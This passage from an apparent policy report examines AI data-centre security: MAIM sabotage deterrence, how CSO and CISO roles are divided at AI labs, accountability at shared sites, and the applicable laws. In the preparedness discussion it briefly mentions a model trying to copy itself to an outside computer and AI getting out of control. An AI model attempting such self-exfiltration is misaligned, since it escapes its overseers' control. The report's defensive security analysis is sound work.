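Premise 3 is weaker. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold questions whether states could see a rival's progress clearly enough for the threat to work. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether its machines are training a superintelligence or serving a shopping website. A new training technique might also bring a project close to its goal without any new construction. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect spies to supply much of the missing information, and also suggest inspections. Spies could probably learn a good deal, because developers find it hard to keep secrets. But a state could still attack a rival needlessly because of a mistaken report, or wait for certainty and act too late.

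Premise 5 depends on the threat being credible. A missile strike on a data centre in the United States or China would be an act of war against a nuclear power. An attacker that fears retaliation may not deter anybody, and one that doesn't fear it could start the kind of war the theory is supposed to prevent. *Superintelligence Strategy* answers that sabotage can start with quieter methods and that states should make the steps of escalation clear in advance. That would help, but a covert attack deters only if the victim recognises it as an attack, and a corrupted training run might look like an engineering mistake.

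The war in Ukraine also shows that two countries may attack each other's data centres even when each can destroy the other's. Ukraine said it was responding to Russian strikes, and Russia kept striking Ukrainian data centres until at least December. The war isn't a direct test of MAIM, because neither country was close to superintelligence. Both had also been at war for years, so the threat of a few more drone strikes added little to what they already faced. But the war does suggest that having vulnerable data centres isn't enough to restrain a state that thinks it has more important things at stake.

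If MAIM is correct, making an AI project harder to sabotage could be dangerous. A leading state that moved its main project into a bunker might appear to be preparing for a race, and its rivals would have a reason to attack before the bunker was finished. Balakovo shows that a data centre can come under attack long before it opens. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that a state could easily escape the threat of sabotage by building bunkers, since they think building underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal data centre. Their estimate is far more pessimistic than Hall's, but they are considering the world's largest AI sites, while he mostly sells much smaller ones. They also recommend building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

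The theory conflicts most directly with the draft SL5 standard, which aims to prevent disruption as well as theft by the most capable states. If SL5 worked, it would first prevent covert sabotage, because isolated networks and vetted staff protect better against hackers and insiders than against missiles. A rival determined to stop the project would then have only the most violent options left.

This isn't a reason to leave data centres unprotected in general. Bollards and guards make a bombing by someone like Pendley less likely without affecting what a foreign air force can do. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves want strong protection against terrorists and other non-state groups stealing weights. A cloud provider that mainly serves banks and hospitals isn't trying to build a superintelligence, so MAIM gives it no reason to stay vulnerable. The conflict arises for the few projects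 that might be trying to build one. Their governments, rather than their security staff, would have to decide whether being open to sabotage makes the country safer.

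## The chief security officer and how the role differs from the chief information security officer

A company's chief security officer (CSO) decides which guards, locks and checks are worth their cost, and answers to the board if those measures fail. In the broadest version of the job, the CSO is in charge of protecting people, buildings, equipment and information. In a narrower version, the CSO covers only buildings and staff, and a separate chief information security officer (CISO) is in charge of information.

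Some companies have used the titles differently. Until 2018 Facebook's CSO, Alex Stamos, ran information security, a job most companies would give to a CISO. Reporters also confuse the two. When Steve Schmidt left Amazon's cloud business for a post at the parent company, CRN's *AWS Gets New CISO As Stephen Schmidt Takes Amazon.com Role* reported that he would be its CISO. Amazon calls him its CSO, and he also runs physical security.

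### Five posts with similar names

| Post | Usual area | A decision the holder might make |
|---|---|---|
| CSO | All security, or only physical and personnel security | Whether a new data centre is ready to receive model weights |
| CISO | Data, software, accounts and networks | Whether to disconnect a server after a suspected intrusion |
| Head of corporate security | Offices, staff, executives and events, and sometimes data centres | How many guards an office needs |
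| Site security manager | Daily security at one site or a few nearby ones | Whether to admit a contractor who isn't on the visitor list |
| Head of preparedness | Harm that a model could do | Whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release |

A site security manager runs the guards from day to day. The job in OpenAI's advertisement *Corporate Security Operations Manager, Mountain View* involves leading and training armed and unarmed guards from outside contractors and dealing with the local police. The listed minimum is 15 years in law enforcement or corporate security, but the job is described as "not primarily an executive, investigative, or policy-leadership position".

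"Corporate security" can mean very different things. At OpenAI, the team with that name protects employees and executives and manages guards. Anthropic uses the name for protecting its people, laptops, office networks and company data, and has advertised for an engineer who will write code as well as lead the team.

The head of preparedness is the easiest of the five to mistake for a CSO. Red Hot Cyber's *OpenAI Hiring Chief Security Officer to Mitigate AI Risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI was offering a new CSO $555,000 a year. DigiBanglaTech's *OpenAI Opens Senior Role to Counter AI-Driven Cyber Risks* (2025) correctly called the post Head of Preparedness. Red Hot Cyber is an Italian publication, and Italian uses the same word, *sicurezza*, for safety and security, which may explain the mistake. OpenAI later appointed Dylan Scandinaro, a former Anthropic employee, according to VOI's *OpenAI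 Hires Former Anthropic Employee as Head of Preparedness*.

According to Red Hot Cyber, the head of preparedness covers threats to mental health, cybersecurity and biosecurity, and AI that learns by itself and gets out of control. These are mostly harms a model could do to other people, whereas a CSO mostly protects the company. The two jobs overlap when the preparedness team finds that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the theft of its weights would then be more dangerous and the company would need better security. Both would also be involved if a model tried to copy itself to an outside computer. But the head of preparedness isn't responsible for sending guards when an intruder climbs a data centre's fence, or for how quickly they arrive.

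The same test helps with other titles. In November 2026 OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former US Secretary of the Army, as Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization. He advises on how AI can strengthen national security and cybersecurity, which is a different job from protecting OpenAI's buildings.

### Answering for the result

Many people can easily share the work of protecting a data centre. A guard watches the door, a contractor installs the cameras and an engineer reads the logs. The accountable person answers for whether these measures are enough. But if two executives are accountable for the same door, each may assume that the other is checking it.

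An accountable executive also needs a budget and the power to refuse. If a CSO asks for a second guard at the loading dock, is turned down, and is later blamed for a theft there, the CSO was never really in charge of the dock. The executive who refused the money should answer for that decision.

Job advertisements often use the word "own" for accountability at a lower level. The person hired as Anthropic's *Lead, Data Center Security Operations (North America)* will "own the physical security program" in a region. The job currently involves no direct management of staff, so contracted guard companies, installers and builders would do most of the work. The lead would be accountable for choosing and supervising these contractors well, but someone more senior would still be accountable for whether the region had enough money and people.

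### Three ways to divide security

A company can put physical and information security under one executive, as Amazon does. Steve Schmidt leads its information security, physical security, security engineering and regulatory teams, according to HumanX's conference biography, *Steve Schmidt*. In an AWS interview, *Right-Sizing Security Across Amazon Businesses* (2025), he says each Amazon business also has its own CISO because he wants somebody thinking about that business's security every day. He compares them using the same measurements, such as how quickly each one fixes known software flaws, and adds special measures where a business needs them. These needs differ because losing a satellite is far more expensive than losing an item from a grocery shelf to theft.

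The second arrangement has two executives, one for each kind of security, whose reporting lines meet only at the chief executive. Outsiders have difficulty confirming this because companies seldom publish their full reporting lines. OpenAI has two such executives, but they may share a boss below the chief executive. Dane Stuckey is its CISO, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became global head of corporate security in August 2025.

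In the third arrangement, a CISO protects information while the department that runs the buildings also runs their security. Microsoft is probably the best-known example for data centres. It has advertised jobs for data-centre security managers in Cloud Operations + Innovation, the division that builds and runs the sites, while its CISO works in a separate security organisation. This arrangement makes it easier to include features such as mantraps in the plans before construction starts. However, the executive responsible for opening the building on time also manages the people who might say it isn't ready.

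### Arguments for and against a single chief

Schmidt argues for joining the two mainly because spies can choose whichever route is easier. As companies get better at protecting their networks, he says, attackers go back to recruiting people and entering buildings. He told SiliconANGLE (2025) that digital security hardly matters once someone has physical access to a laptop.

Schmidt also thinks that important information gets lost between departments. An intruder in a lobby may be a minor matter for the guards. If the intruder is in a cupboard full of network switches, the CISO's staff need to know immediately, but a guard may not recognise the equipment. He says Amazon relies on experienced people to notice when two events that look harmless separately are worrying together, since no system could yet do this reliably in early 2025.

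Combining badge and network records can make it much more likely that a flagged employee is a thief. Suppose that 5 of a company's 10,000 employees are stealing. Unusual badge records flag 60 per cent of the thieves and 2 per cent of everyone else, and unusual network activity independently does the same. Each list contains three thieves and about 200 innocent people, so about 1.5 per cent of the names belong to thieves. An average of 1.8 thieves and about four innocent people appear on both lists, so about 31 per cent of the names on the combined list belong to thieves. The company should keep the separate lists too, because the combined list misses 64 per cent of the thieves.

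A large company can also save money by sharing staff and tools. Schmidt estimates that keeping one engineer on call at all times takes about seven people, allowing for holidays and other absences. Ten businesses that each ran their own version of the same system would need 70 people, while a shared team might need only seven.

One argument against combining the two roles is that few people know both how to train armed guards and how to investigate a hacked server, so a single chief will probably understand one side much better than the other. Most candidates for the top security job at a technology company come from information security, and they may give physical security too little of the budget. Schmidt is unusual in having spent years at the FBI before running cloud security.

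A single chief who controls the door records, the network logs and the team that investigates employees could also hide a crime or a mistake more easily than two rivals could. A company can reduce this risk by having internal auditors report to the board rather than to the CSO.

A company with two separate chiefs can get some of the benefits of a merger by giving a joint team access to both sets of records. Thiergart and colleagues call for such a team to deal with insider threats. Under the US government guidance they reprint, agencies handling classified information must also put a senior official in charge of their insider threat programme. Without such a person, a joint team might find a suspicious pattern and then argue about who should act on it.

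Professional bodies have encouraged companies to appoint a senior security executive, but most companies haven't put all their security work under one. ASIS International, an association of security managers, publishes a standard called *Chief Security Officer — An Organizational Model*, last issued in 2013, which describes the CSO as a senior leader with a company-wide view of security risks. In 2019 its research foundation published a survey of more than 1,000 security professionals in the United States, Europe and India. It found that 24 per cent worked in organisations that had combined physical security and cybersecurity, and 52 per cent in organisations that had combined at least two of physical security, cybersecurity and business continuity, which plans how a company keeps running after a disaster.

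In the same survey, 96 per cent of organisations that had merged functions reported positive results. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because many respondents ran the merged departments and had a reason to call them a success. The survey also didn't measure whether the companies had fewer thefts. It covered all kinds of industries, and a joint chief may be more useful to a company whose most valuable secret is stored on machines in a few buildings.

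For an AI developer, the argument about lost information seems the most persuasive. Someone can steal the weights, which are data, by entering a building, so the hardest cases will often concern both departments. A developer with separate chiefs can manage this if it decides before an emergency which of them takes charge.

### What AI companies have made public

OpenAI and Anthropic organise data-centre security differently. The table shows how, based on their announcements and job advertisements as of December 2026, and includes Amazon for comparison.

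| | Amazon | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | A CISO for each business | Dane Stuckey, CISO | Vitaly Gudanets, CISO; Jason Clinton, deputy CISO |
| Physical security | A team under the CSO | Aristedes Mahairas, global head of corporate security | For data centres, the Data Center Security Engineering team |
| Executive over both | Steve Schmidt, CSO | Unclear from public statements | Probably Rahul Patil, chief technology officer |

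OpenAI's job posting *Data Center Physical Security Regional Lead* places the role in Corporate Security. The regional lead oversees vehicle barriers, doors, mantraps, cameras and alarms, and works with architects while they design a site. OpenAI wants at least 12 years' experience in corporate security, the police or the armed forces.

Anthropic's team is part of engineering. The company's *Data Center Security Engineer* says the team is responsible for security "from the physical facility up to the booted node" (a server that has started up). Its *Data Center Physical Security Lead* describes the job as designing layers of defence for all data centres built to Anthropic's specification, rather than managing guards and cameras. This arrangement should make it easier to deal with attacks such as TEE.fail, in which someone opens a server to defeat its software. But an engineering team may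 have less practice at managing guards or talking to the police.

Anthropic advertises a salary of $405,000 for its North American operations lead, while OpenAI's regional lead would earn $162,400 to $225,000. The comparison is rough because the jobs aren't identical and both companies also offer shares or other benefits, but it suggests that Anthropic is recruiting for a more senior or more technical post.

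Anthropic announced that Patil would oversee engineering, including security. The Stack reports that Gudanets came from Netflix and that Clinton, the previous CISO, stayed as his deputy. Hill adds in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix* that Gudanets had earlier spent over a decade at Google. These sources do not establish whether Gudanets is accountable for physical security at the data centres or whether he reports directly to Patil.

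OpenAI's security titles have been harder to follow. When Dane Stuckey joined in 2024, SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* described Matt Knight as Head of Security, while Maginative's *Former Palantir CISO Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI* called the two men co-CISOs. heise online's *From Palantir to OpenAI* reported that Stuckey would be responsible for the security of models and systems. When Knight announced his departure in January 2026, Storyboard18 (2026) called him vice president and CISO. By March, Thiergart and colleagues listed Stuckey as CISO, but it is unclear whether he took over all of Knight's duties.

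Google has divided the CISO's job by business. Thiergart and colleagues list Phil Venables as a former CISO of Google Cloud and Vijay Bolina as a former CISO of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Physical security had a separate head in 2024, Chris Rackow, the vice-president of global security. It is unclear from these titles whether the cloud business, the laboratory or Rackow's department would be accountable if weights were stolen from one of Google's data centres.

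Guy Rosen became Meta's CISO in 2022, and the company has had a separate chief global security officer for its buildings and staff. Constantin reports that Meta's Superintelligence Lab has its own building in Menlo Park, which even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter. Microsoft named Igor Tsyganskiy CISO in December 2023. xAI runs its own large data centres around Memphis, so it can't leave their security to a cloud provider, but that doesn't show which executive is responsible for it.

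### Approving a site

The draft SL5 standard gives the CSO or site security manager the authority to accredit each red zone, which means certifying that the finished rooms meet the standard before protected information enters them. But an official outside the company gives the equivalent approval for the government's own classified rooms.

An official who works for the developer will be under pressure to approve a site's opening. If the site's accelerators cost $2 billion and lose their value evenly over four years, each idle day costs about $1.4 million. A site security manager who delays the opening for a week over a badly fitted shielded door would cost the company nearly $10 million, and would probably have to explain the delay to much more senior people. A CSO would find it easier to refuse, especially one who doesn't report to the executive in charge of construction.

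The draft lets the developer choose either official. It would be sensible for an outside specialist to test the building first, then for the site manager to prepare the evidence and the CSO to decide. OpenAI and Anthropic would also need to decide who counts as the CSO for this purpose, since none of the senior security officials they have publicly named in 2025 and 2026 holds that title.

OpenAI already needs outside approval for its classified work. OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* describes a post overseeing the construction, accreditation and operation of SCIFs and similar rooms. The government customer designates the Contractor Special Security Officer (CSSO) and Contractor Program Security Officer (CPSO). The holder works for OpenAI but can't substitute the company's approval for the customer's.

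### Exceptions and stopping work

No site follows every rule all the time. A mantrap breaks, or a supplier can't deliver a shielded rack for three months. Somebody then has to decide whether to stop using the room or allow an exception. In its advertisement for a regional lead, Anthropic asks for someone who "can explain when you chose not to apply a control and why".

Whoever grants a security exception should record the reason, the temporary protection, who accepted the risk and when the exception ends. If a mantrap breaks, for example, the temporary protection might be two guards at the door for ten days. The end date is important because staff get used to a temporary arrangement and stop seeing it as a problem. Someone senior should also review all the exceptions together, because five site managers might each accept a small gap without realising that an intruder could pass through all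 five on the same route.

OpenAI's advertisement for the classified post requires "the judgment and authority to stop or escalate activity that would violate security requirements". The authority to stop is the stronger power, because a manager who has it can prevent the violation at once, whereas one who can only escalate has to persuade somebody else while the activity continues.

It makes sense to let fairly junior staff stop things but only senior staff restart them. A guard should be able to turn away a delivery without asking anyone, because a wrong decision causes a delay of only a few hours. Halting a training run across thousands of accelerators is much more disruptive, so a company might require the CSO and the head of computing to agree first. That requirement should not apply while someone is stealing the weights, because a thief might need only eight minutes to copy the compressed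 model in the earlier example.

### Leading a response and reporting to the board

Suppose a technician finds an unknown device plugged into a server at two in the morning. The physical security team wants to keep everyone out of the room and find out who installed it. The CISO's team wants to inspect the server before it loses the contents of its memory. The operations team wants the server back in service. These aims are all reasonable, but someone has to decide which comes first.

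Anthropic makes its regional lead responsible for responding to physical incidents and investigating them. But nobody may know at first whether an incident is physical. A company could put the CSO in charge of any incident that involves both a building and a computer, until the facts show that one department can handle it alone. A company with two separate chiefs could decide in advance which of them would lead the response at each site, and practise with both teams.

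Boards usually hear about security through a committee. Schmidt says Amazon's board has one solely for security, whereas many companies leave the subject to the audit committee. His reports to it cover the same few measurements each time, a topic the directors have asked about, and recent attacks on other companies. He also explains why Amazon was or wasn't affected by those attacks. He avoids jargon and warns against giving directors too many numbers.

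He always reports on how quickly Amazon fixes software flaws, which he considers the most important security control. An AI developer should probably add a regular measurement of physical security, such as the share of sites where a recent test showed that the remaining barriers would delay an intruder for longer than the guards take to arrive. Otherwise, directors might read reports on software for years without learning that one data centre depends on a distant police station.

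In May 2024, OpenAI created a safety and security committee to advise its full board. The next month, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, joined the board. OpenAI described him as a leading expert in cybersecurity. His experience should help directors ask good questions, but a board supervises the people in charge of security rather than managing security itself.

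### Protecting staff and executives

The same team may guard a company's data centres and its leaders, as Corporate Security does at OpenAI. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees to stay inside its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a man who had been linked to Stop AI, a protest group. The group said it was committed to non-violence and that he was no longer a member.

*Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026) reports that threats against AI executives rose sevenfold in 2026. Such an increase can reflect better reporting or more public attention as well as more danger. Most people who make threats never carry them out, but security staff still have to assess each threat.

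Anthropic spent $2.75 million in 2025 on protecting its chief executive, Dario Amodei, more than four times his salary. Dina (2026) traces the figure to the company's filing for its stock-market listing in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*. Lin notes that it was a fraction of what Meta spends on protecting Mark Zuckerberg.

Spending on bodyguards tends to go to the most famous people, who are the most likely targets for someone angry about AI. A spy who wants model weights may be more interested in an unknown engineer who can approve copying them. A company with 50 custodians of its weights could spend $55,000 a year on each of them for the cost of Amodei's protection. That could pay for home alarms, travel advice and someone to call if a stranger threatened their family, though not for bodyguards.

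Constantin, summarising a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that a Russian faced charges of stalking staff at Palantir, an American data company, and that someone had bugged a meeting room at OpenAI. OpenAI now keeps its private and public meeting rooms in separate areas and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff. In its filing, Anthropic warns that it expects more job applications from people using false identities, and that states or competitors could pressure employees after they join.

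These threats are a good reason for the people who protect executives to work closely with those who vet and monitor staff. An employee who reports being followed may need protection, and may also be under pressure to hand over access. A bodyguard would notice the need for protection, and an insider-risk analyst would notice the pressure. If the two work in different departments, a CSO or another senior executive has to make sure that they talk to each other and don't treat a frightened employee as a suspect.

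### Named officials in other industries

A federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, requires American companies that handle classified government information to name the people in charge of security. Each company must have a senior management official, a facility security officer who supervises daily compliance, and a senior official for insider threats. One person may hold more than one of these posts, and everyone who holds one needs a security clearance. The senior management official appoints the other two but must remain accountable for the facility and may not delegate that accountability.

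Electricity companies follow standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). One of them, CIP-003, requires each company to name a "CIP Senior Manager" (CIP stands for "critical infrastructure protection") and to record any change within 30 days. This manager has overall authority for meeting NERC's cybersecurity rules, which include physical protection for important control computers, and must approve the company's main security policies at least every 15 months. The manager can delegate authority for specific actions, unlike accountability under Part 117, but must document the delegation. Regulators can fine a company more than $1 million a day for each violation.

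Both systems make it harder for executives to claim after a failure that security was somebody else's job. Inspectors know whom to call, and a security officer who needs money can point out that a named superior will have to answer for refusing. Neither system guarantees good decisions, since a company might appoint someone with an impressive title and little influence, or choose someone mainly to take the blame. The rule against delegating accountability reduces that risk by keeping a senior manager responsible.

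OpenAI's advertisement suggests that the rules are oddly uneven. A small room where its staff read classified documents needs officials whom the government can identify and question, but holding a frontier model's weights doesn't by itself bring a commercial data centre under the same rules, even if those weights are worth more to a foreign state than most of the documents.

A developer could copy the useful parts without waiting for a law. Its board could name one executive for each site that holds weights, record what that executive may delegate, and require them to sign the accreditation and every long-term exception. This would cost almost nothing at a site the developer owns. Where another company employs the guards, the executive would also need a contract that lets the developer inspect the site and stop the work.

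## Who answers for a site that several companies share

A frontier model may run on servers that a cloud provider owns, in a hall that the provider leases from a building owner, behind a door that a security company guards. The developer often has a contract only with the cloud provider, and may never have spoken to the company whose guards decide who gets near the model's weights.

A developer can contract out the work of protecting its weights, but it still bears the loss if someone steals them. Suppliers' contracts commonly limit damages to about a year's fees. If a guard company earns $3 million a year from a site and a thief copies weights that cost $500 million to train, such a limit would cover 0.6 per cent of the training cost. The developer might not be able to claim even that, because it has no contract with the guard company.

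### How cloud providers divide the duties

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. AWS protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs virtual machines. The customer protects its own applications, data and accounts, and chooses what to encrypt. The boundary depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual machine has to update its operating system, but AWS does this for a customer who rents a storage service.

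AWS lists physical controls among those that a customer "fully inherits". In auditing, a company inherits a control when it counts another company's control towards its own requirements. A developer whose rules require a guarded entrance can cite Amazon's guards. This saves thousands of customers from each inspecting the same entrance, but any weakness there affects them all.

The model has only two parties. If the provider leases the building, there are usually at least four, and their duties typically divide as follows.

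| Company | What it usually controls | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Accounts, its own software, encryption keys, choice of site | Its board, customers and regulators |
| Cloud provider | Servers, drives, rack alarms, the list of people allowed into the hall | The developer |
| Building owner | Entrance, building doors, cameras, power and cooling | The cloud provider |
| Guard company | Hiring, training and shifts of the guards | The building owner |

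In a colocation centre, the developer may own the servers and lease the hall. It then takes on most of the duties a cloud provider would otherwise have, as well as its own.

### What a customer may inspect

According to Packt's textbook chapter *AWS security responsibilities*, AWS gives customers audit reports because they can't visit its data centres. This restriction makes sense because giving tours to thousands of customers would let many strangers into the buildings.

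A colocation tenant can usually enter its own cage, test its own locks and ask for records of who went in, but it generally needs the landlord's permission to test the guards. A developer that rents a whole building can bargain for more, such as visits at short notice, hired testers who try to get in, and camera footage after an incident. It should also require its cloud provider to get the same rights from the landlord, because otherwise the provider may agree to an inspection it has no power to arrange.

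Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required European banks' contracts for critical computing services to include rights of access, inspection and audit, so banks don't have to bargain for them. No law gives AI developers comparable rights over the data halls that hold their weights.

### What an audit report proves

Anyone reading a SOC 2 report on a shared site should first check which companies it covers. Under the "carve-out" method, the auditor leaves out a supplier's controls and notes that the audited company relies on them. Under the "inclusive" method, the auditor tests the supplier's controls too. A cloud provider's carve-out report could be clean without any test of the landlord's entrance, so a developer that receives one also needs a report from the landlord, and perhaps another from the guard company.

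These reports also list the controls that customers must operate themselves, such as encrypting data or removing former employees from access lists. If nobody at the developer reads the list, the auditor's favourable opinion may depend on controls that the developer is not operating.

Sampling limits the evidence further. Suppose staff remove 2,000 drives a year and mishandle 20 of them, any one of which may be enough for a thief. An auditor who checks 40 removals at random has about a one in three chance of finding even one mistake, so the report is weak evidence about rare failures.

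### A hypothetical case: the drive in the van

Suppose a developer rents a hall of servers from a cloud provider, which leases the hall from a building owner. The owner hires the guards, and the provider hires a maintenance contractor. The provider's software predicts that a drive will fail and issues a work order. When the contractor's technician arrives, the guard finds his name on the provider's list, checks his passport and lets him in. He opens the rack, and an alarm sounds in the provider's control room. An operator there dismisses it because it matches the work order.

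The technician fits a new drive and leaves with the old one. His employer has until the end of the next working day to deliver it for shredding, so he locks it in his van overnight, as the contract allows. A thief opens the van, copies the drive in about half an hour and puts it back. The next day the shredding firm destroys the drive and issues a certificate with the correct serial number.

The drive held a copy of the model's weights. The developer had encrypted its main storage, but its training software also saved checkpoints on drives inside the servers. The provider offered optional encryption for those drives, but nobody had switched it on.

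| Company | What it controlled | What work it did | What it is accountable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The encryption key, which it never created for this drive | Set up the training software | The weights, wherever they are |
| Cloud provider | The drive, the rack alarm and the hall's access list | Ordered the repair and dismissed the alarm | The drive until its destruction, including its contractor's handling of it |
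| Building owner | The doors and their alarms | Hired and instructed the guards | Admitting only people on the list |
| Guard company | The guards at the door | Checked the technician's name and passport | Following the owner's instructions |
| Maintenance contractor | The drive between the rack and the shredder | Replaced, stored and delivered it | Delivering the right drive on time |

Every company met the terms of its contract. The guard had no instructions to search people on their way out, the van was locked, and the drive reached the shredder on time. The developer was free to leave the drive unencrypted. An auditor would find that the work order, entry record and destruction certificate all matched.

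The gap arose because each of the two largest companies relied on the other to protect the data. The provider allowed drives to spend a night in a van because it expected customers to encrypt anything important. The developer left the drive unencrypted because it expected the provider to destroy old drives safely. If a site replaces 200 drives a year at random times, at least one drive would be in a van overnight about 42 per cent of the time.

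Encryption would have been the cheapest fix, and shredding on site would also have worked. The developer could find such gaps in advance by tracing one real drive from the rack to the shredder with all the companies present. The developer's own executive should lead the exercise, because only the developer is accountable for the weights along the whole route.

### The law in December 2026

The rules that might apply to a site that several companies share differ in whether they cover physical security, whether they name someone who must answer for it, and who can check compliance.

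| Rule | Status | Physical security | Accountable person | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Not mentioned by name | None named | The state, mainly from documents and reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Not mentioned by name | A contact for the regulator | A new state office; no required audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Cybersecurity is the stated subject | A contact for the regulator | An independent auditor every year |
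| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models; fines since August 2026 | Yes | No specific officer | The European Commission |
| EU NIS2 Directive | In force through national laws | Yes | The management body | National authorities, including by inspection |
| UK infrastructure designation | Since September 2024 | Yes, through government help | None | Nobody, under the designation alone |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Not mentioned by name | A board committee | An auditor the company hires |

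### Three American states

California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe "cybersecurity practices" that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. Carrying away a drive is a transfer, so a court might decide that these practices include physical measures. But if a framework covered only digital security, the state might struggle to show that the developer had broken the law.

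The law is firmer once a developer has made a promise. If it says in its framework that it searches everyone leaving a data hall, and it doesn't, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is less than the $1.4 million a day that idle accelerators cost in the example of a delayed opening, so a large developer may worry more about the publicity than the penalty.

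SB 53 applies to the company that trained the model. The cloud provider, landlord and guard company have no duties under it unless they also train frontier models. Developers must report a theft of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and they have 15 days to do so, so the copied drive wouldn't have to be reported straight away. The act also protects employees who manage these risks when they report serious dangers or violations, but a guard employed by another company probably doesn't qualify.

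New York's RAISE Act originally came closer to covering the building's physical security. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported that developers would need reasonable "administrative, technical, and physical" protections. The replacement text from the New York State Senate (2026) instead uses California's wording about cybersecurity practices. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours but still requires a report only if somebody has been hurt.

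Accounts of New York's RAISE Act differ on whether developers must name a responsible person. Global Relay, a compliance company, says they must choose a senior employee to ensure compliance, which probably reflects the earlier version of the act. The law firm Wiley's summary of the final act, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), mentions no such duty, but describes a disclosure statement that lists the developer's names, addresses and main owners. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says New York and Illinois both require developers to identify "responsible contacts". A contact has to respond to the regulator, which is a much smaller duty than being accountable for a stolen model.

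A new office in New York's financial regulator can write further rules on reporting and publication, and could use that power to ask developers how they supervise the buildings they rent. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois will also require large developers to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same starting date for the duty to have a framework, so as of December 2026 there is nothing yet to audit.

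According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the audit report must state any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor has to sign it, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. Although the auditor who signs is answerable for the report, the signature doesn't make a company executive answerable for the site.

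Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that developers must give auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. That should include the developer's own site records. A landlord's guard instructions are harder to obtain if the developer never negotiated a right to see them. The Illinois audit could therefore give developers a reason to put that right in their contracts before the audit begins.

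The US federal government used to require AI developers to report how they protected training and model weights, both physically and online. Belfield (2024) described this requirement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* and suggested stricter security rules and inspections of data centres as later steps. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the requirement in January 2025.

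### European rules

The EU AI Act makes the developer responsible for the building even if another company owns it. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure". In the drive case, the developer couldn't defend itself simply by saying that a contractor owned the van.

Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice agree to track every copy of their weights, limit entry to data centres to people who need it, and inspect the sites for unauthorised people and devices. Tracking every copy might have revealed the unencrypted ones in the servers. Signatories also agree to assign responsibility at several levels of management for the most serious risks, but the code doesn't require a CSO or any other particular officer.

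Its reporting rule is broader than those of the American states. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of becoming aware of it, whether or not anyone has been hurt. In the drive case, however, the developer may never find out about the breach.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand security information from these developers and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The articles on these powers mention documents and access to the model, but not visits to data halls. The Commission could ask for the contract that allowed the overnight stop, if it knew to ask, but it would find it much harder to discover an unlocked door.

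The EU's NIS2 Directive, which covers cloud and data-centre providers, gives national authorities a clearer right to inspect the sites of the most important ones. It requires providers to protect the "physical environment" of their systems as well as the systems themselves, and detailed rules from 2024 cover power, perimeters and entry. Boards must approve and oversee the security measures, and countries must make it possible to hold board members liable. If a major provider ignores repeated orders, authorities can seek to have its chief executive temporarily banned from holding a management post.

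NIS2 doesn't treat a company's own data centre as a data-centre service if the company uses it only for its own purposes. A developer that trains models in its own building could therefore fall outside the rules for those services, although the AI Act would still apply. Two developers with identical halls could face different inspectors depending on whether they rent or own them.

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers fences and guards in more detail than any other EU law. It calls for barriers, detection equipment and access controls, and requires each critical company to appoint a liaison officer. Governments had until July 2026 to decide which companies were critical. But the directive exempts digital infrastructure from most of these duties because NIS2 already covers it. The power company that owns the substation outside a data centre may therefore have a more explicit legal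 duty to build a fence than the data centre's operator does.

### Britain's designation of data centres

The UK made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gives operators closer contact with the security agencies and help from government during an emergency. The designation is a policy decision, so it doesn't itself require an owner to build a wall, name a responsible executive or admit an inspector.

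The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would add legal duties for operators of data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or at least ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own business. Operators would have to manage risks to their service and report serious incidents, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, would supervise them. Even if Parliament passes the bill, many of the duties would not begin until ministers make further regulations.

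Designation can also decide who gets help first, which matters more in a war or a long power cut than in a burglary. *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (Rajic, 2026) urges US policymakers to consider the physical protection of data centres because so much of daily life depends on them. A government that gives data centres priority could reasonably ask for something in return, such as the name of the executive in charge of each site.

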